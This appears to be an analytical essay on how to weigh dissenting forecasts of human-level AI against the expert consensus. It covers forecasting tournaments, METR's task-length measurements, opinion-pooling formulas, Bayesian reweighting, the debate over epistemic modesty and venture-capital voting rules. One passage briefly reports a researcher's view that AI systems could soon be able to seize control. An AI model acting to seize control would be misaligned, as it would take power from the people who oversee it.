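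Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade once most firms had adopted it. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. The quarterly productivity growth figure of 2.1% shows no sign of the Goldman boost, but adoption hasn't reached the level at which the bank expected one. The effect Acemoglu estimated would be under 0.1 points a year, too small to see in a quarterly figure. His forecast is ahead so far, mostly because a small effect is hard to distinguish from one that hasn't started.

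Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how far adoption can lag behind ability. Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Brooks expects something similar with humanoid robots, and mocks a robot company's chief executive for saying they will be in 10% of American homes by 2030.

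AI is not spreading slowly compared with earlier technologies. Electric motors took about 25 years from the first factory installation to reach 25% of factory power, while a quarter of American firms were using AI four years after ChatGPT's release. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user if it does anything with AI, whereas the motor figure measures the share of factory power that motors supplied. A sceptic who says "decades" could still be right about how much work AI does, but the share of firms using it has grown faster than the history of electricity would suggest.

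Spending on AI has also outrun the forecasts, including those of people who expected a lot.

### Forecasts since 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results for 421 people who forecast the events of 2025 for the newsletter AI Digest, and these are the best evidence on spending. Many of the forecasters were junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date, so as a group they were optimistic dissenters.

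| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
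| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters beat a no-change forecast on every measure except public concern. Their revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, partly because the question gave an out-of-date starting number.

Within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in the tournament's short-run forecasts than those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks that transforming the economy will take decades even though AI keeps passing tests. On that view, a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is almost no evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

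The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about an AI that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100, the experts would give it an even chance by roughly 2057.

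This consensus is surprisingly cautious. Its definition leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than the one in the 2023 survey, yet the date is later. The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress before. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would manage programming tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, up from an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured just over three hours for a new Anthropic model. The experts also forecast that AI would manage eight-hour tasks in 2030. METR had earlier found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate AI would reach eight hours around March 2027.

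Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030, well above the median forecast. The institute plans to find out who was most accurate on questions like this and what else those forecasters believe.

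METR's November estimate changed some prominent people's minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who took the steadier-progress side in the olympiad disagreement, now thinks AI systems could be able to seize control within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also lists many people who remain unconvinced. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027. Journalists and bloggers chose these individuals because their views had changed, and the most recent panel figures date from six months earlier. By those figures, anyone who expects human-level AI before 2030 is still an optimistic dissenter.

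## How much weight a dissenting AI timeline deserves

Someone who expects human-level AI before 2030 disagrees with most of the experts who answer surveys, and many people have to make plans before anyone knows who is right. The record of past dissenters can't settle the matter, but it can help a reader choose a probability somewhere between the two views. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. State the consensus and the dissent as probabilities of the same event by the same date.
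2. Give the dissenter a starting weight.
3. Change that weight according to how well each side predicted earlier events.
4. Adjust it for things the scores miss, such as who gains if people believe the forecast.
5. Combine the two probabilities, then decide separately what to do about the result.

Step 1 is enough to settle some disputes. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' answers ranged from 2040 to 2116 depending on how Grace and colleagues asked the question, and Daniel Kokotajlo's changing medians referred to three different milestones. A dissenter who predicts 2030 for one milestone may not disagree with a panel that predicts 2050 for a harder one.

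### Combining two probabilities

Suppose the consensus gives an event a 20% chance by some date, a dissenter gives it 80%, and the dissenter's weight is 0.2. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities:

$$0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.32$$

Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds instead, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

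$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx -0.83$$

That makes the odds 0.435 to 1, so $p$ is about 30%. The choice of rule hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when the dissenter is nearly certain, as the table shows for the same 20% consensus and weight.

| Dissenter's probability | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16% | 5% |
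| 1% | 16% | 12% |
| 80% | 32% | 30% |
| 99% | 36% | 45% |
| 99.99% | 36% | 68% |

Linear pooling keeps the answer between 16% and 36% whatever this dissenter forecasts. Under log-odds pooling, the dissenter's influence grows with their certainty, and a forecast of 100% would override everyone else's.

Theorists disagree about which rule is right. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that geometric pooling can be defended as a route to the truth, but linear pooling only as a procedure. For yes-or-no events, geometric pooling is the same as log-odds pooling. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for linear pooling. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into three periods, and each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Log-odds pooling gives each period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, even though AI has to arrive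 in one of them. According to the essay, linear pooling is exactly right when one source is reliable, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which is which.

Linear pooling can also fail badly, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the linear average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Log-odds pooling gives about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter noted that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaging log odds has consistently beaten averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions.

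Linear pooling seems the better default for AI timelines because forecasters are disagreeing about theories more than making noisy guesses about one quantity. Some expect AI to automate its own research, while others expect it to spread like electricity, and at most one of these theories is close to right. If log-odds pooling gives a very different answer, at least one forecaster has claimed near-certainty, which the record of long-range forecasts does not justify. Kahn and Wiener expected to agree with at least 90% of the forecasts on their list, but about 45% proved correct.

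### What past results do to the weights

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) sets out the standard Bayesian method, which multiplies each forecaster's starting weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The method suits linear pooling, because each weight is then the chance that its forecaster is the reliable one.

The 2022 tournament on existential risk shows how the method works. On its four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply:

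$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

A reader who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should then favor the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results came largely from language models improving faster than nearly anyone expected. If the four questions are effectively one, the right ratio is that of a typical question, about 3 to 1.

The truth is somewhere in between, because the four questions only partly overlap. Two were about mathematics, one was about reading long texts, and one covered many school and university subjects, so someone could have been right about the reading and wrong about the olympiad. If the four count as two independent questions, the ratio is 8 to 1.

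| The four questions count as | Odds for the experts | Experts' weight, from an equal start |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 3 to 1 | 74% |
| Two questions | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Four questions | 65 to 1 | 98% |

The experts were also more optimistic on the tournament's climate questions, and there their optimism made them less accurate. Their win on the AI questions is therefore not a reason to give optimists more weight in general, and a weight earned on AI questions should apply only to AI questions. The drawback is that such narrow weights rest on very few results.

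Reweighting also has a limited effect on the forecasts that matter most. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute lists as still open the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%, weighting the experts 3 to 1 gives 7%, and weighting them 65 to 1 gives 9%. No weighting can give more than 9%, even if both groups were far too low. That is a serious possibility, because both underestimated AI on all four of the settled questions, and it is the main reason to include an outside dissenter in the pool.

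A dissenter's starting weight is a matter of judgement, since nobody has measured what it should be. One defensible choice is to treat the dissenter as one member of a panel of twenty, with a weight of 5%. To reach 20%, the dissenter must then have given about five times as much probability as the panel to what happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, months before the tournament experts gave it 8.6%. That one success raises a weight of 5% to about 9%. Three successes of that size on unrelated questions would raise it from 5% to 25%.

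Suppose a dissenter gives the Bostrom question 50%, about what Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of human-level AI implied. With a weight of 0.2, against a reweighted panel at 7%, the pooled answer is 16%. (The panel's figures date from 2022, and expert opinion has moved towards Legg since, so a present-day calculation should start higher.)

The method also limits the harm from misjudging somebody. If a reader gives a dissenter a weight of 0.2 and updates by this rule, the probability they give to the full set of outcomes in any run of questions will be at least 80% of the consensus's probability and at least 20% of the dissenter's. Listening to a crank at that weight therefore does little harm, while the harm from ignoring a dissenter who turns out to be right has no limit.

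### What the scores leave out

Calculating how much weight a dissenter deserves requires all of their forecasts, with dates, including the ones that failed. Ray Kurzweil's case shows why someone other than the forecaster should do the scoring. A dissenter who offers only a list of successes should stay at the starting weight. Someone who publishes a graded list that includes the misses, as Kokotajlo's group does, at least makes the calculation possible.

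A dissenting timeline should get more weight if it rests on a measured trend or a tested mechanism, since trend-based forecasts did much better than the expert panel in Mullins's archive. Kurzweil's forecasts show the limits of this, because he often assumed that a trend would speed up. Most short AI timelines similarly assume that AI will accelerate AI research. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is some evidence for this, so these dissenters deserve more weight than they did a year ago. But the timelines differ greatly across the range of speed-ups that METR thought plausible.

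Several dissenters who agree may provide no more evidence than one. Suppose that a reader and two dissenters all start at 20%, and new evidence moves each dissenter to 40%. Each dissenter's odds have risen from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. If the dissenters found separate evidence, a reader who trusts them should apply the factor twice and go to 64%. If they both relied on the same essay, the reader should apply it once and stop at 40%. The people who shortened their timelines after METR's estimate were mostly reacting to one measurement, so treating each of them as separate evidence exaggerates the case for shorter timelines.

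A forecaster's financial interest lowers the weight a forecast deserves because of what economists call the lemons problem. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) explains, a buyer learns little when the seller of a used car says it runs well, since the seller of a bad car would say so too. Suppose every AI executive with evidence of imminent human-level AI says it is near, and so do 80% of those without evidence, because the claim attracts investors. Hearing an executive say it multiplies the odds that the evidence exists by only 1.25. If disinterested people with evidence would also always say it, but only 20% of those without evidence would, hearing it from one of them multiplies the odds by five. The executives' promises about self-driving cars that Rodney Brooks collected fit this pattern. Sceptics can have interests too, as OPEC did when it forecast few electric cars. A forecast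 that goes against the forecaster's interest deserves extra weight.

The kind of claim matters at least as much as the person making it. In recent years, consensus forecasts have mostly predicted advances in AI's abilities later than they came, which is a reason to give optimistic dissenters more weight there. On adoption, optimists have tended to expect change too soon, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiologists. The same person can therefore deserve a weight of 0.2 on whether AI will pass some test by 2028 and much less on whether it will have replaced most office workers by then. A sceptic can deserve more weight on the second question than on the first.

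A good record on short-range tests should also count for less in forecasts of human-level AI, because the AI Digest forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 no better than the others.

### Deferring to informed opinion

People disagree about whether this exercise gives dissenters too much credit or too little. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of anyone equally well informed. By this standard, a reader who finds a short timeline convincing should count that view as one opinion among many and otherwise believe what the experts believe.

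Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's reasons, yet Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either judge. Adam knows this too, so he should also say 60%. If he objects that he can see how strong his own reasons are, Lewis answers that the 80% already includes those reasons, so moving above the average because of them would count them twice.

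Lewis argues that experts' past mistakes don't justify amateurs in rejecting expert opinion. A bias that afflicts economists probably afflicts amateur economists too, and the professionals still know more. Lewis describes even good mavericks as a kind of "epistemic venture capitalist", whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. When such a person attacks the consensus, informed people should become less confident in it but shouldn't change sides. In the worked example, this is the move from 20% to 32%.

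Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) makes the best-known case for trusting one's own reasons. He accepts that it is foolish to think one has spotted a mispriced share, because thousands of professionals would already have profited by correcting the price. But that reasoning applies only where someone can profit from correcting the error. Elsewhere, errors persist when the people in charge gain nothing from fixing them, when those who know better can't prove it to those who decide, or when several parts of a system would have to change at once.

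His best example is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he thought was costing the country trillions of dollars. Slate Star Codex illustrates the central bankers' incentives with made-up scores. They score +10 if the economy does well under either policy. If it collapses, they score 0 under tight money, which is respectable, and −10 under loose money, which is not. A banker could therefore believe that loose money was better and still not risk it. The Bank later changed its policy, the economy improved, and most economists now accept the criticism.

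AI timelines meet some of these conditions. A researcher who gives the consensus date of 2047 loses little by being wrong, while one who says 2027 may look foolish within a year. But people who expect AI before the consensus date can buy shares in AI companies, and survey respondents usually answer anonymously. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to trust this consensus less than a market price, but it doesn't show whether the consensus date is too early or too late.

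The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar criticism in *Why Be Contrarian?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Broken institutions explain why a person acting alone can sometimes do better than official advice, as a driver with a map can do better than road signs placed to keep traffic off certain streets. They don't explain how a reader could pick the right side when experts disagree, as they do about AI timelines. That requires judging better than the disputing experts, not just better than the average person. Yudkowsky answers that people can train themselves out of common errors, and that about a tenth of undergraduates already avoid any given bias in laboratory tests. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that such training identifies the people who are right.

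In the Good Judgment Project's data, forecasters' scores on other questions predicted their accuracy, but their self-rated expertise didn't. A scored record, unlike a feeling of competence, can therefore justify trusting one's own judgement over the crowd's.

Yudkowsky also says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people accomplishing great things. Scott Alexander objects on Slate Star Codex that modesty exists to prevent mistakes, such as buying a time-share after a persuasive sales talk, and that nobody becomes famous for a mistake they didn't make. This is the selection effect again. He compares the book's advice to an investment guide that tells everyone to buy lots of stocks and comes in a package addressed to Warren Buffett.

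### Where deference gets into trouble

Anyone who defers to experts must first decide who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether an explosive thousands of times more powerful was possible. Explosives specialists would have said no, and Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. Choosing between them takes some understanding of the physics, and deference was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. For AI, the candidates include machine-learning researchers, superforecasters, economists and the staff of AI companies. The company staff have the best information and the largest financial interest.

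Modesty can also lead to conclusions that many people would refuse to accept. Most people in the world believe in God, and Yudkowsky asks why modest atheists don't move towards that view. Lewis does, giving theism a probability of about 10%, mainly because some very able people believe it. Lewis also concedes that most philosophers who study disagreement reject so strong a form of modesty, so a consistently modest person ought to give modesty up unless it is exempt from its own rule. Many philosophers hold that rational people must regard their own standards of reasoning as among the most reliable available. Daoust gives a narrower reply in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, arguing that people with limited abilities need not do so when they work together, as jurors do.

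The most practical objection to deferring is that if everyone defers, nobody adds information. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each mixing a private estimate with the average so far, and found that the more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the truth. If each person gives half the weight to the earlier average, the first guess still makes up 11% of the average after a hundred people, instead of the 1% it would make up if nobody deferred.

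Lewis's solution is to keep two numbers, one for how things look "by my lights" and one for "all things considered". It is better to publish the first, because other people can average it without counting anyone twice. Suppose Adam's own estimate is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. After hearing Adam's estimate, Beatrice tells people 60%. Charlie then averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%, but the average of the three original estimates is 53%. People who run surveys of AI timelines rarely ask respondents which number they are giving. If many respondents adjust their answers towards earlier surveys, the consensus will be slow to move when the facts change.

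A dissenter can test a supposedly decisive argument by showing it to experts. If they change their minds, the argument was as strong as it seemed, and if they don't, the dissenter should lower their estimate of its strength. Lewis describes a bet based on this test. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case, and the sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves significantly towards it. Otherwise the contrarian pays.

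Lewis is more convincing about what most readers should believe, because few of them have a record of scored AI forecasts, but Yudkowsky gives better reasons not to trust the consensus completely. Their positions are closer in practice than they sound, since both are compatible with giving a good dissenter a weight of 0.2.

### Acting on a forecast one doubts

A forecast can be probably wrong and still worth preparing for. If an event has probability $p$, and a precaution costs $C$ and saves $B$ if the event happens, the precaution is worth taking when

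$$pB > C$$

A company that sees only a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 should take any precaution that would save the company more than ten times what the precaution costs if such AI arrives by then.

The same formula shows that some arguments about probability matter little. To be worth taking, a precaution has to save more than five times its cost at a probability of 20%, and a little over three times its cost at 32%. Moving from 20% to 32% therefore changes the decision only for precautions that save between about three and five times their cost.

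Precautions against AI arriving late matter most when a decision is hard to reverse. A hospital that gave Hinton's forecast about radiologists a 30% chance in 2016 could reasonably have bought scan-reading software early, since it could cancel the contract. Closing its training programme would have been unwise, because radiologists take years to train and there was still a 70% chance that the hospital would need them.

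### One partner's vote

Venture capital firms have formal rules for acting on minority opinions. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms, and 35 responded. These firms' investment committees had about ten partners on average. For seed investments, the earliest and riskiest kind, 60% of the firms let a single enthusiastic partner, or "champion", make the deal whatever the others thought. Another 30% let a champion go ahead unless someone used a veto. Vetoes seem to have been rare, since a champion was enough in practice at 90% of the firms.

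The same firms have much stricter approval rules for more mature companies. Only 20% used the champion rule for the next round of funding, and fewer did for later rounds, when most required a majority or a consensus. *Catching outliers*, the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, reports that partners said they use the rule because it helps them find the few companies that succeed enormously.

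Malenko and colleagues built a model to explain why this might be sensible. In the model, each partner sees a different aspect of a start-up, such as the team or the product, and the start-up's value is the sum of all the aspects. If values have heavy tails, meaning that a few are vastly larger than the rest, a very high value usually comes from one extraordinary aspect and several mediocre ones. Most partners will then see something mediocre in the best company and vote against it. If values follow an ordinary bell curve, the best companies are good in most respects, and most partners will vote for them.

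Their numerical example has five partners and 25 investments. It gives the chance that at least one investment returns ten times the money or more:

| Voting rule | Chance of at least one tenfold return | Implied chance per investment |
|---|---|---|
| One champion is enough | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| Majority | 20.2% | 0.9% |
| Unanimity | 15.0% | 0.6% |

The last column assumes that the investments succeed or fail independently. Even under the champion rule, about 97% of the champions' choices miss the tenfold return, so the rule is good for finding outliers but isn't a reason to believe any particular champion. These odds come from a model fitted to the industry, and the survey shows how firms vote but not whether firms with champions earn more. The investor Marc Andreessen does report that partners' combined scores don't correlate strongly with eventual returns.

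The partners who think a colleague's view is probably wrong still let the colleague spend a limited sum on it, but they require wider agreement before spending more. A government or a company could treat a short AI timeline the same way. It could let one well-informed dissenter on its staff start a small project, such as a plan for mass retraining or a test for dangerous abilities, and make larger spending depend on later evidence.

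The comparison with venture investing fails in several places. A venture firm makes many investments, and one great success pays for the failures, whereas AI will arrive only once. An investor can't lose more than the stake, but a policy based on the wrong timeline can do damage well beyond its budget. The partners in a firm also know different things about each company, while people who argue about AI timelines mostly look at the same published measurements.

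The champion rule also works poorly when champions have private interests. Malenko and colleagues show that if partners gain personally from their pet projects, they back too many poor ones, and an ordinary vote works better. They suggest this is one reason large companies rarely use the rule for their own research. A dissenter who would run the new project, or whose company would sell the product, has the same kind of private interest.

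Venture capitalists aren't reliable forecasters. Barnett (2015) studied thousands of software firms with Elizabeth Pontikes and found that investors follow one another into fashionable markets, and that the companies funded in these waves were the least likely to go public. An investor who champions a company in a fashionable market isn't really dissenting. Similarly, someone who adopts a short AI timeline now, after several prominent commentators have done so, may be following other people instead of the evidence.
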